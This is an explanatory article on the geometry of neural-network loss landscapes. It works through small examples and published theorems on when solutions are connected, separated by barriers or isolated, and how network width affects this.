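# Disconnected and isolated solutions in loss landscapes

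## What it means for solutions to be connected, separate or isolated

A loss landscape is the graph of a machine learning model's error against its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training searches for weights that make the error small, and any setting of the weights that does so is a solution. A model usually has many solutions, often infinitely many. They may be connected, forming one region in which the weights can move gradually from any solution to any other without making the model worse on the way. They may be separate, falling into several regions with bad settings in between. A solution may also be isolated, with no other good setting near it.

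Whether solutions are connected, separate or isolated matters for predicting what a search will find and whether averaging two trained models gives a third good one. Arguments about this easily go wrong, mostly because people treat "non-convex", "full of local minima", "disconnected" and "isolated" as degrees of the same problem. They are different properties, and a model with two weights is enough to show this.

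### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Once this arrangement is fixed, the weights alone determine what the network computes. A setting of all n weights is a point in an n-dimensional space called parameter space, and each point in that space specifies one version of the network.

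The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data, which is a list of inputs, each paired with a desired output. A common choice is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output, summed over the list. Low loss on the training data does not guarantee good answers on new inputs.

The standard search method is gradient descent. At the current weights w, the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and the method repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives step k as w_{k+1} = w_k − h∇L(w_k), where h is the step size. If h is small enough, each step lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. The formula uses only the gradient at the current point, not the rest of the landscape.

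A global minimum is a weight setting with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum only needs a loss at least as low as that of nearby settings. It is a bad local minimum if some distant setting has a lower loss, and gradient descent can end at one.

None of this causes trouble when the loss is convex, which means that for any two settings w and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

L(λw + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λL(w) + (1 − λ)L(v).

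The inequality means that along the straight line from v to w, the loss never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. If v and w are both global minima, every point between them is also a global minimum. A convex loss therefore has no minimizer, one, or infinitely many, as Petersen and Zech point out, and its minimizers form a connected set. Every local minimum is also global. The loss of a neural network is typically not convex in the weights, so these properties need not hold.

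### A model with two weights

Take the model f(x) = abx, with two weights a and b. It is about the smallest network that deserves the name: the input x goes to a single hidden neuron, which multiplies it by a, and the output layer multiplies the result by b. Let the training data be the single point x = 1, y = 1, and let the loss be

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)). Suppose gradient descent starts at a = 2, b = 0.25, where the loss is 0.125. The gradient there is (−0.125, −1), and a step of size 0.1 leads to (2.0125, 0.35), where the loss is about 0.044. A few more steps bring ab very close to 1.

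The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that when a network has more weights (n) than data points (d), its global minima usually form a surface of dimension n − d rather than scattered points. This example has two weights and one data point, so the dimension is one and the minima form a curve.

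The sublevel set at height c is the set of all weight settings with loss at most c. For the two-weight model with c below ½, it contains the settings where ab lies between 1 − √(2c) and 1 + √(2c). At c = 0.1, for example, ab must lie between about 0.55 and 1.45, which gives two bands, one around each branch. Two solutions belong to the same connected component if a continuous path of solutions joins them. (Topologists distinguish connectedness from path-connectedness, but the two differ only for contrived sets that nobody expects to find in a neural network.) The hyperbola has two components, and so does the sublevel set at 0.1.

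No zero-loss path can join the two branches, because a is positive on one and negative on the other. Any continuous path between them must pass through a = 0, where ab = 0 and the loss is ½. The barrier between two solutions is how far the loss must rise between them, along either the best path or a stated path. Here the best path runs straight from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) through the origin, where the loss peaks at ½, so the barrier is 0.5. The sublevel sets give the same value. As c increases, the two bands widen until, at c = ½, they touch at the origin and become one piece. Petersen and Zech include a similar example as an exercise, a network with one neuron in which every path from a positive slope to a negative slope must pass through a constant function.

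The number of branches depends on the network's depth. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that the minima of a linear network with l layers form 2^(l−1) connected components when all its weight matrices are square and the data matrices are invertible. Two layers with one weight each give the two branches. A model abcx with three weights has four, one for each combination of signs whose product is positive.

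A solution is isolated if there is no other solution within some positive distance of it. The solutions of this model, which form the hyperbola, are disconnected, but none is isolated. For example, the loss is zero at (1, 1), at the nearby point (1.01, 1/1.01), and at other points as close to (1, 1) as one likes.

### Adding a penalty, then a second neuron

In practice engineers often add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. The name for this is regularization, and the usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For the two-weight model the new loss is

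L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² + (β/2)(a² + b²),

with β a positive number that sets the strength. Let β = 0.1.

For a given product p = ab, the sum a² + b² is at least 2|p|, with equality only when |a| = |b|. The penalty is therefore at least β|p|, and the smallest possible loss for a given p is ½(p − 1)² + β|p|. For β below 1, this is minimized at p = 1 − β, which is 0.9 here. Since ab = 0.9 and |a| = |b|, the only solutions are a = b = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and a = b = −√0.9 ≈ −0.949. The loss at both is ½(0.1)² + 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.095. In *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, Eshima and Yamada (2026) find the same balance in a more realistic family, one-input networks with this penalty, where each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal absolute value at every global minimum.

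The curve has shrunk to two isolated points about 2.68 apart. Any path between them still has to cross ab = 0, where the data term is ½ and the penalty cannot be negative, so the loss there is at least 0.5. The straight path through the origin never exceeds 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5 − 0.095 = 0.405.

In a continuous space, whether solutions are isolated depends on requiring the exact minimum loss. If we accept any loss up to 0.1 instead of requiring 0.095, each isolated point becomes a small oval, reaching about 0.07 from its centre along the short axis and 0.22 along the long axis, and every solution in it has others arbitrarily close. Because the loss is continuous, any setting with a loss strictly below the threshold has a neighbourhood of settings that are also below it. The two pieces, however, stay separate for any threshold below 0.5.

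The definition of "isolated" also varies slightly between papers. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) calls a solution isolated if no continuous path leads from it to any other solution. This differs from the definition based on distance only for unusual sets, such as the set of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, where other points lie arbitrarily close to 0 but no path connects 0 to them.

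Adding a second hidden neuron connects the two solutions. The network becomes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with the penalty still at β = 0.1 on all four weights. Applying the same inequality to each neuron shows that the loss is smallest on the circle where b₁ = a₁, b₂ = a₂ and a₁² + a₂² = 0.9. The minimum loss is still 0.095 and the model still computes 0.9x, but the two solutions previously separated by a barrier of 0.405 now both lie on this circle. At one of them, the first neuron's weights are 0.949 and the second's are zero. A quarter of the way round the circle, the first neuron's weights are zero and the second neuron supplies the entire slope. After another quarter turn, the first neuron's weights are −0.949 and the second's are zero again, so the first neuron has changed sign while the loss stays constant. Proofs about network width are needed to establish how far this result extends,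 and experiments are needed to find out what happens in large trained networks.

### Four claims that people confuse

A loss can be non-convex, have bad local minima, have disconnected solutions, or have isolated solutions. Bad local minima and disconnected solutions each imply that the loss is non-convex, because a convex loss has neither. An isolated solution implies that the solutions are disconnected, provided at least one other solution exists. These are the only implications among the four properties that hold in general.

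The two-weight model without a penalty is non-convex and its set of global minima is disconnected, yet it has no bad local minimum. Its gradient vanishes only on the hyperbola and at the origin, which is a saddle point because the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along a = −b. From (2, −1), where the loss is 4.5, raising b steadily to ½ lowers the loss all the way to zero. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, define a spurious valley as a connected component of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum. A loss has no spurious valleys exactly when, from every starting point, some path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever going up. The two-weight model meets this condition even though its minima lie on two separate branches, because the path can end on either one.

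A small change to the penalty creates a bad local minimum. If the penalty pulls the weights toward 0.1 instead of zero, it becomes (β/2)((a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.1)²), and the two minima no longer have equal loss. The loss is about 0.077 at a = b ≈ 0.954 and about 0.115 at a = b ≈ −0.943. Only the first point is now a solution, so the set of solutions can't be disconnected, but gradient descent that starts with both weights clearly negative will get stuck at the second.

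An isolated solution can be easy to find. For the model f(x) = wx, the loss ½(w − 1)² is convex and its only solution, w = 1, is isolated. Gradient descent reaches this solution from any starting point.

| Model and loss | Non-convex | Bad local minimum | Solutions disconnected | Isolated solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wx, no penalty | no | no | no | yes |
| abx, no penalty | yes | no | yes | no |
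| abx, penalty toward 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| abx, penalty toward 0.1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| two hidden neurons, penalty toward 0 | yes | no | no | no |

Connectedness does not make the loss convex, even near the solutions. On the positive branch of ab = 1, the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both solutions, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), ab = 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.158. Any two points on a curved valley floor, however close, have a midpoint slightly off the floor. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) makes this observation in general. Where solutions form a curved valley, the loss is non-convex even locally, whereas isolated minima in models with few weights generally sit in small bowls where the loss is convex. The penalized model fits that description, since its loss is convex around each of its two isolated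 minima and becomes non-convex only further out.

### When weights can take only two values

Everything so far relied on weights that vary continuously, but some models allow only a few values per weight, sometimes as few as two. If we restrict a and b to −1 and +1 and drop the penalty, only four settings remain. The solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with loss 0. The other two settings, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), give ab = −1 and loss ½(−2)² = 2.

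The two solutions are isolated under both definitions, but so is every solution of every such model, which makes both definitions useless here. No continuous path leads from one allowed setting to another, so every solution is isolated under the definition with continuous paths. Every solution is also isolated under the definition with "some positive distance", because any two different settings are at least one change of sign apart.

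Whether solutions with two-valued weights are connected depends on the chosen distance or set of allowed moves. The usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of weights differ. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are at Hamming distance 2. If a search can flip only one weight at a time, each solution has two neighbours, both with loss 2, so each solution is isolated and the barrier between them is 2. If the search can flip two weights at once, the solutions are neighbours and there is no barrier between them, although the loss values are the same.

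The choice of radius matters more as the number of weights grows. A model with 1,000 two-valued weights has 1,000 settings one flip away from any given setting and 499,500 exactly two flips away. A statement that a solution is isolated therefore needs to give the radius within which there is no other solution, such as Hamming distance 1 or 5 per cent of the weights. Isolation at distance 1 is a weak property that a slightly cleverer search can get around. Isolation out to a fixed fraction of the weights is much stronger, since the number of settings within that radius grows exponentially with the size of the model.

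Restricting the weights to ±1 also isolates solutions that were not isolated before. With continuous weights, the solution (1, 1) has neighbouring solutions on both sides along the hyperbola ab = 1. The restriction removes those neighbours without changing the function at (1, 1).

### Separate points and separate functions

All the solutions of the unpenalized two-weight model f(x) = abx compute the same function, f(x) = x, even though they form a hyperbola with two components and infinitely many points. A statement about separate solutions can therefore refer to either parameter space, which is the set of weight settings, or hypothesis space, which is the set of all input-output functions that the model can express. For this model, hypothesis space consists of all lines through the origin, one for each slope p.

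In terms of p, the loss is ½(p − 1)², which is convex with a single minimum. More generally, Petersen and Zech show that when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, it is also convex in the function the network computes, and the non-convexity comes from how that function depends on the weights. However, the functions a fixed network can express typically do not form a convex set, so the average of two of them may be one the network cannot express. Searching over functions instead of weights would therefore not generally be a convex problem.

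Representing functions by weights can also add points where the gradient vanishes even though a small change in the function would lower the loss. At a = b = 0, the gradient of the two-weight loss is zero, but the slope of ½(p − 1)² at p = 0 is −1, so a small increase in p would reduce it. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) calls points like this spurious, because they come only from the way weights encode functions, and distinguishes them from pure critical points, which reflect the geometry of the function space.

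Many weight settings give the same function because networks have symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. In the two-weight model, multiplying a by any nonzero number g and dividing b by g is a symmetry. A positive g moves the solution along its branch, and a negative g moves it to the other branch. The penalty is larger when the weights are unequal, so it rules out movement along a branch, but flipping both signs leaves it unchanged, so exactly two isolated points remain. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys similar symmetries in larger networks. Neurons that use ReLU, the function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, allow rescaling by positive numbers. Neurons that use the S-shaped function tanh allow a change of sign. Rescaling is continuous, so it extends a single solution into a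 connected family, whereas a change of sign produces a copy elsewhere but does not itself provide a path to it.

The most important symmetry that produces copies of a solution is permutation symmetry. If we reorder the neurons of a hidden layer and each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. The network computes the same function, but it is at a different point in parameter space. If a layer has m neurons and no two of them have the same weights, its m! orderings are m! different points. Ten neurons give 3,628,800 copies of one network, and a hundred give about 9 × 10^157. For a network with several hidden layers, the total number of copies is the product of the counts for each layer.

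A network with two ReLU neurons, f(x) = w₁·ReLU(u₁x) + w₂·ReLU(u₂x), shows how the loss changes between such copies. The data points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the loss is again half the summed squared error. The weights u = (1, −1), w = (1, 1) give f(x) = |x|, which fits perfectly. Swapping the neurons changes u to (−1, 1) and leaves the function the same. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, u is (0, 0), so the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is 1. On a better path, u₁ first falls to zero, which spoils the fit only at x = 1. The first neuron then gradually replaces the second on the negative side, and finally u₂ rises to 1. The loss never exceeds ½ on this path, and no path does better, because at some point on every path neither neuron responds to one of the two data points. The barrier is 1 along the straight line and ½ along the best path, so a barrier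 height means little unless the path is specified. Eshima and Yamada prove that the unpenalized solutions for such one-input networks form exactly two components at this width. Here, swapping the neurons maps each component onto the other.

In some settings, the global minima are all permuted copies of one another. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) considers a ReLU network that learns to imitate a target network with the same number n of neurons, where only the incoming weights can vary. The loss has exactly n! isolated global minima, but they all compute the target function, so they are a single solution if we count functions rather than points. Permuted copies can also be connected. In the penalized linear model with two hidden neurons, swapping the neurons takes a solution to another point on the same circle of solutions.

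Solutions that are separate in parameter space can also encode different functions, rather than being copies of one another. Kim and colleagues, who distinguish the set of optimal weights from the set of optimal functions, give a small example with the data points (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1), ReLU neurons that may add a constant to their input, and a penalty strength of β = 0.1. With two neurons, the optimal weights fall into separate pieces that encode two different functions. One function is constant at 0.95, and the other is a trough that equals 0.95 at both data points, drops to 0.475 between them, and rises without limit outside them. Both have a penalized loss of 0.0975. Reordering the neurons cannot turn one into the other, and at x = 10 the first gives 0.95 and the second about 4.35.

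## How the width of a small network joins or separates its minima

The two-neuron network for |x| has a barrier of ½ between its two orderings, and adding a third neuron removes it. Suppose the first neuron is active on positive inputs, the second is active on negative inputs, and the third has an outgoing weight of zero. The third neuron's incoming weight then has no effect on the output, so we can change it to match the first neuron's. Next, we gradually shift the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the third, keeping their sum constant. The first neuron's outgoing weight is now zero, so we can change its incoming weight to match the second's and shift the second's outgoing weight to it. The second neuron can then replace the third in the same way. The first two neurons have now swapped places, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout.

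Proofs that wide networks have connected minima mostly rely on this procedure. It needs a spare neuron, one whose outgoing weight can fall to zero without raising the loss. The problem is therefore to find how wide a layer must be, measured in neurons, to guarantee a spare one.

### One neuron more than there are samples

Nguyen (2021) shows in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that, for every training set of N distinct samples, every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons. An earlier result by the same author required 2N neurons.

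The number N + 1 comes from counting. Each neuron's outputs on the N samples form a list of N numbers. At most N such lists can be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Among N + 1 neurons, then, at least one has a list that is a weighted sum of other neurons' lists. Say the third neuron's list equals twice the first's minus the second's, and the third neuron's outgoing weight is 0.5. We can lower that weight to zero while raising the first neuron's outgoing weight by 1 and lowering the second's by 0.5. The outputs on the training samples never change, so neither does the loss, and the third neuron is now spare. (The outputs on other inputs may well change. A path of constant loss is not necessarily a path of constant function.)

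To join two settings A and B, both with loss at most c, Nguyen first moves each one, at constant loss, to a point where N of its neurons have independent lists. The spare-neuron procedure then gives A's neurons the incoming weights of B's neurons, one at a time, still at constant loss. The two networks then have identical first layers and differ only in later layers. In a two-layer network, only the output weights still differ, and the loss is convex in them, so a straight line completes the path without going above c.

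For this last step, deeper networks also need later layers that get narrower towards the output, and an activation function that is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU meets the activation condition, unlike plain ReLU, because it replaces ReLU's flat half with a gentle slope. At any depth, the loss must be convex in the outputs, and the activation must not be a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself, which rules out straight lines.

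If every sublevel set is connected, there are no spurious valleys (pieces of a sublevel set that contain no global minimum). Having no spurious valleys is a weaker property, and Nguyen cites earlier work showing that N neurons are enough to guarantee it. A network with exactly N neurons can therefore have no spurious valleys and still have disconnected global minima. The two-weight model abx, with one sample and one hidden neuron (N = 1), is an example.

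### Why N neurons can fail

Nguyen uses a determinant to prove that N + 1 cannot be lowered to N for all data sets. The determinant of a square matrix is zero exactly when the columns are linearly dependent, and swapping two columns changes its sign. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), the determinant is ps − qr.

Suppose a two-layer network with k hidden neurons, where 2 ≤ k ≤ N, can fit the data exactly, and k of the samples have linearly independent desired outputs. Let F be the k × k matrix of hidden-layer outputs on those samples, with one row per sample and one column per neuron. Let W be the matrix of output weights and Y the matrix of desired outputs on those samples. At a global minimum, FW = Y. Because the k rows of Y are linearly independent, F must have full rank, so its determinant is not zero.

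Swapping two neurons gives another global minimum. It also swaps two columns of F, which reverses the sign of the determinant of F. The determinant changes continuously along any continuous path between the two minima, so it must be zero somewhere on the path. At that point FW cannot equal Y, so the loss is above its minimum.

A small example gives a lower bound on the barrier. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, with desired outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let two ReLU neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1. Each neuron responds to one sample, so F is the identity matrix and its determinant is 1. Swapping the neurons changes the determinant to −1, so any continuous path between the two arrangements must pass through a point where it is zero. At that point the network's two output rows are proportional to each other, and the closest such pair to (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a summed squared error of 1. With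 the usual factor of ½ in the loss, the barrier is at least ½. The sign change of a in the model abx is the 1 × 1 case of this argument.

The condition on the desired outputs is restrictive, because k of them can be independent only if the network has at least k outputs. A classifier with one output for each of ten classes can meet the condition with at most ten hidden neurons, and a network with a single output never meets it once there are two neurons to swap. The result rules out a general guarantee that minima are connected at width N, but it does not show that networks of that width usually have disconnected minima.

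### Networks with one input need three neurons

The network for |x| has a single output, so the determinant argument does not cover it, but its minima still form two components. Eshima and Yamada explain this case completely. A ReLU network with one input and no biases can only compute two half-lines that meet at the origin, each with its own slope. Its unpenalized loss is minimal when both slopes have their least-squares values. This means that the products of incoming and outgoing weights must sum to one fixed number over the right-facing neurons and to another over the left-facing ones.

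The minima are connected when the network has at least three neurons. With only two, each slope needs one of them, so there is no spare neuron. The theorem assumes inputs of both signs and nonzero least-squares slopes. The three-neuron threshold holds for any number of samples because the data enter only through the two slopes.

A penalty on the squared weights does not change this threshold, as long as it is weak enough that both slopes stay nonzero. The minima are then two isolated points with two neurons, one for each ordering of the neurons, and a connected set with three. A strong enough penalty leaves the all-zero network as the only minimum. The penalty has a much larger effect on the size of the set. For a sufficiently large width m, Eshima and Yamada find that the unpenalized minima have dimension 2m − 2 and extend without bound, while the penalized minima have dimension m − 2 and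 all lie at the same distance from the origin. With 100 neurons, and so 200 parameters, the penalty reduces the dimension from 198 to 98.

### The staircase of connectivity

With more inputs, the minima of a penalized network can pass through several stages between isolated points and one connected set as the network gets wider. Kim and colleagues call this the staircase of connectivity and prove it for two-layer ReLU networks with one output, a penalty on the squared weights and a strictly convex loss.

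The penalty partly disables the spare-neuron procedure, because every nonzero weight adds to the penalty and an idle neuron can no longer move its incoming weights around freely. Kim and colleagues instead rewrite training as a convex problem. They replace each neuron's incoming weights u and outgoing weight θ with the single vector |θ|u, and sort these vectors by the sign of θ and by which training samples activate the neuron. Within each group, the network's output is linear in the vector. At the optimum, each neuron's penalty reduces to β times the vector's length. All optimal solutions give the same outputs at the training samples, and each group allows only one direction. The solutions can differ only in how much of each direction they use. These amounts cannot be negative, and together they must produce the same optimal outputs.

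The non-negative amounts that satisfy these linear equations form a polytope, a connected, convex shape with flat sides, such as a segment, a triangle or a cube. But each nonzero amount needs its own neuron, so a network with m neurons can reach only the points with at most m nonzero amounts. For example, the non-negative amounts with c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1 form a triangle. Points at its corners have one nonzero amount, points along its edges have two, and points in its interior have three. A one-neuron network can therefore reach only the three corners, which are isolated from each other. A network with two neurons can reach the whole outline, and one with three can reach the whole triangle. In other polytopes, the route between two corners can also pass through points that need more neurons than either corner does, so a network with only enough neurons for the corners cannot follow that route.

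The smallest and largest numbers of neurons in an irreducible solution, m* and M*, determine the steps of the staircase. A solution is irreducible if its active neurons have linearly independent output lists on the training data. Each list has N entries, so M* is at most N. As the width grows, the optimal set changes as follows.

- At m* neurons it is a finite set of isolated points.
- At m* + 1, some solutions form continuous families. One neuron can divide into two aligned copies, with weights multiplied by √(1 − t) and √t, and the output and the penalty stay the same for every t from 0 to 1.
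- At M*, at least one isolated solution remains.
- At M* + 1, no solution is isolated, and a path of solutions joins each one to all its reorderings.
- From m* + M* or N + 1 neurons on, whichever is smaller, the whole set is connected.

The sum m* + M* arises because no network on the straight line in the polytope from an irreducible solution to one with m* neurons has more neurons than the two solutions combined. The bound N + 1 matches Nguyen's, though it requires a different proof. Kim and colleagues also show that every sublevel set of the penalized loss is connected when the network has at least N + 1 neurons.

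### Two data points, worked through

Their example with the data points (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1) is small enough to work out by hand. A flat function and one with a dip are both optimal. Each neuron computes θ·ReLU(ax + b), and the penalty, with β = 0.1, applies to a, b and θ.

A neuron's penalty, 0.05(θ² + a² + b²), is at least 0.1 times |θ| times the length of (a, b). The efficient neurons therefore give the most total output at the two data points for a given length of (a, b). When θ = 1 and (a, b) has length one, the highest possible total is 2, and exactly three directions of (a, b) reach it.

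| Neuron | (a, b) | Output at −√3 | Output at √3 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right-facing | (√3/2, ½) | 0 | 2 | ½ |
| left-facing | (−√3/2, ½) | 2 | 0 | ½ |

Any network with outputs f₁ and f₂ at the data points has a penalty of at least 0.05(f₁ + f₂). The loss is therefore at least ½(f₁ − 1)² + ½(f₂ − 1)² + 0.05(f₁ + f₂), which is smallest at f₁ = f₂ = 0.95. There the data term is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, so the total is 0.0975. A network reaches this value only if every active neuron is one of the three efficient types and has a positive outgoing weight.

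If the right-facing and left-facing neurons each have amount t, the flat neuron must have amount 0.95 − 2t. The amounts add up to 0.95 for every t, so the penalty is always 0.095. The polytope is a segment, with t running from 0 to 0.475. The flat function is at t = 0, and the dip is at t = 0.475, where the flat neuron's amount is zero. At x = 0 the output is 0.95 − t.

With one neuron, the flat function is the only solution, and a single weight setting produces it. With two neurons, the optimal set has three pieces. One is a curve along which two flat neurons contribute varying proportions of the flat function. The other two are isolated points that both compute the dip function and differ only in the order of the right-facing and left-facing neurons.

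At width 2, no path of solutions connects the curve to either isolated point. Along such a path, the output at x = 0 would change continuously from 0.95 to 0.475, so it would equal 0.7 somewhere. An optimal network with that output has t = 0.25 and needs all three types of neuron, so it needs at least three neurons. At width 3 the whole optimal set is connected, as the staircase predicts with m* = 1, M* = 2 and N = 2.

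The barrier at width 2 is low, however. The path out of the dip with the lowest peak loss turns one neuron, say the right-facing one, towards the flat direction until it is just about to respond to the other data point. The neuron is least efficient there, with an output of 1.73 instead of 2 for the same length, and the best achievable loss is about 0.1048. This is 0.0073 above the minimum loss of 0.0975. If a loss of 0.105 counts as good enough, the flat function and the dip are in the same component with only two neurons.

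The example also depends on an exact tie in loss between the flat function and the best dip. If the data points move in to ±1.7, the flat function still has a loss of 0.0975 but the best dip has 0.0988, so the flat function is the only optimum. At width 2, the dip is still a bad local minimum. If the points move out to ±1.8, the dip has the lower loss, at 0.0948. Kim and colleagues conjecture that data chosen at random would produce such a tie with probability zero.

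If they are right, most data sets have a simpler staircase than the general theorem allows. Without ties, there is only one irreducible solution apart from reorderings, so m* = M*, and one neuron beyond that number connects all the optimal solutions. The number of neurons the optimal solution uses then sets the threshold, which may be far below the number of samples.

Training can still fail to reach a global minimum, even when every starting point has a path to every global minimum along which the loss never increases. Such paths exist in the two-point example with three and five neurons, but when Kim and colleagues ran gradient descent at these widths, some runs ended at a higher loss.

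### Disconnected minima at any chosen width

A network can have far more neurons than the task needs and still have disconnected minima. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) show this for two-layer ReLU networks with one output in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*. For any width h, they construct a data set that two neurons are enough to fit, but on which the global minima of a network with h neurons are disconnected.

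Their samples have h + 2 inputs and labels of 1 or 0. The i-th sample labelled 1 has i as its first input and i − 1 as its second. The other h inputs take turns being 1, and while one of them is 1, the rest are −1 on the earlier samples and 0 on the later ones. Each sample labelled 0 has one input equal to −1 and the rest equal to 0.

Two different networks fit this perfectly. One uses two neurons and a negative output weight to subtract the second input from the first, since i − (i − 1) = 1. The other uses all h neurons, each of which passes on one of the h alternating inputs, and all its output weights are positive. On any path from the h-neuron network to the two-neuron network, some output weight must reach zero. When the first one does, at most h − 1 neurons are active, all with positive output weights.

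A network with h − 1 neurons and only positive output weights cannot fit the data. The neurons' contributions cannot cancel each other, so every active neuron must output 0 on the samples labelled 0, which means none of its incoming weights can be negative. The weights on the first two inputs must then be zero, because those inputs keep growing while the label stays at 1. A neuron that combined two of the alternating inputs would respond too weakly whenever one was 1 and the other −1. Each alternating input therefore needs its own neuron, and h − 1 neurons are too few.

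The same reasoning shows that the h-neuron solution is disconnected from its reorderings, because no neuron can change its input along a path of minima. Each of the h! orderings therefore lies in its own component, and at least one more component contains the two-neuron solution.

This does not contradict Nguyen's theorem, because the data set always has more than three times as many samples as the network has neurons. For h = 10, the smallest version has 36 samples. Kuditipudi and colleagues fix the width first and then build data that separates the network's minima, whereas Nguyen fixes the data and then widens the network.

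Spurious valleys follow the same pattern. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, Venturi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with more neurons than samples has no spurious valleys, but that for any number of ReLU neurons, some datasets produce one. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another ReLU network with more weights than it needs, whose zero-loss settings form two separate components.

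### How fast barriers shrink as width grows

A yes-or-no threshold does not show how high a barrier is, and the barrier of 0.0073 in the two-point example would hardly matter in practice. Baturin (2026) bounds the height directly in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*. The networks have n inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Each neuron's vector of incoming weights has length at most one, and the penalty is on the absolute values of the output weights. The loss must be convex in the output and change no faster than some fixed rate, which allows the usual classification loss but not squared error.

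Baturin proves that in a network with m neurons and n ≥ 2 inputs, any two parameter settings below a fixed loss level are joined by a path whose barrier, the amount it rises above that level, is at most a constant times m^(−1/(n−1)). This holds when the fixed level is above the lowest loss that networks of any width can approach. If the level instead follows the best loss at each width, the bound weakens to m^(−1/(n+1)). With one input and four or more neurons, the barrier is zero.

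The proof extends an argument by Freeman and Bruna. Each neuron's incoming weights can be rescaled to length one, which makes them a point on a sphere in n dimensions. With enough neurons, some of these points must lie close together. Merging a cluster of nearly identical neurons into one changes the output only slightly and frees the rest. The freed neurons are given the weights of a small, good reference network, and the output weights are then shifted onto those neurons. The same steps, starting from the other end of the path, lead to the same reference network.

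This bound depends on the number of inputs, n, but not on the number of samples. Halving the fixed-level bound takes 2^(n−1) times as many neurons, a factor of 2 for two inputs and 8 for four. For the 784 pixels of a small image, the factor is about 10^235, so for ordinary data the bound is not useful for networks that anyone could build. The dependence on n is also why the construction of Kuditipudi and colleagues is not a counterexample to a bound of this kind, since their data gain an input with every neuron added.

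Barriers in Baturin's experiments were much lower than the theory requires. The networks had one, two or four inputs, 384 training points and between 8 and 128 neurons. At width 8, some pairs of trained networks had large barriers on the best path found. For all 720 pairs with 16 neurons or more, the loss on the best path found rose at most 0.0000166 above the chosen level, compared with 0.0027 to 0.0955 on straight lines between the same networks. Nguyen's threshold for 384 samples would be 385 neurons, but here 16 were enough to make the barriers negligible, though only between networks that training had found. From width 32 on, every one of those networks had neurons to spare, because the penalty had switched off at least four.

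### When samples far outnumber neurons

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes. Nguyen's guarantee would need a first layer of 60,001 neurons, while the determinant argument for disconnected minima applies only up to ten. Neither result covers widths from 11 to 60,000, the range that includes practically every network for this task. For penalized networks with several outputs, Kim and colleagues prove that a path along which the loss never rises leads to every global minimum once the width exceeds the number of samples times the number of outputs, which is 600,000 here. Large language models have vastly more training samples than neurons in any layer, so they fall even further short of the widths that Nguyen's and Kim's results require.

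A network with fewer than N + 1 neurons may therefore have connected or disconnected minima, and the number of samples alone doesn't determine which. A width of N + 1 guarantees a spare neuron even when the data make the neurons' outputs as independent of one another as possible. With more structured data, fewer neurons are enough. One-input networks have a spare neuron from width 3, whatever the number of samples, while the h-neuron solution of Kuditipudi and colleagues has none at any width h, because each neuron has a separate role in fitting their data.

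Connectivity can also be studied for particular solutions instead of whole landscapes. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a solution dropout-stable if, roughly, half the neurons in each hidden layer can be removed and the rest rescaled without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. They prove that any two such solutions are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε. To construct the path, they first zero out half of each network, then copy the remaining half of the second network into the zeroed half of the first and shift the output weights to the copy. The theorem holds for ReLU networks of any depth and for any number of samples. Whether it applies to a given network depends on whether training produced a dropout-stable solution, which has to be measured.

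## Whether the solutions of large trained networks are connected

The width theorems don't settle whether the solutions of most practical networks are connected, so researchers test trained networks. They train two networks from different random starting weights, look for a path between the two solutions, and measure the loss along it. If the loss stays low along the whole path, the two solutions are connected at that level of loss.

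### Curved paths between separately trained networks

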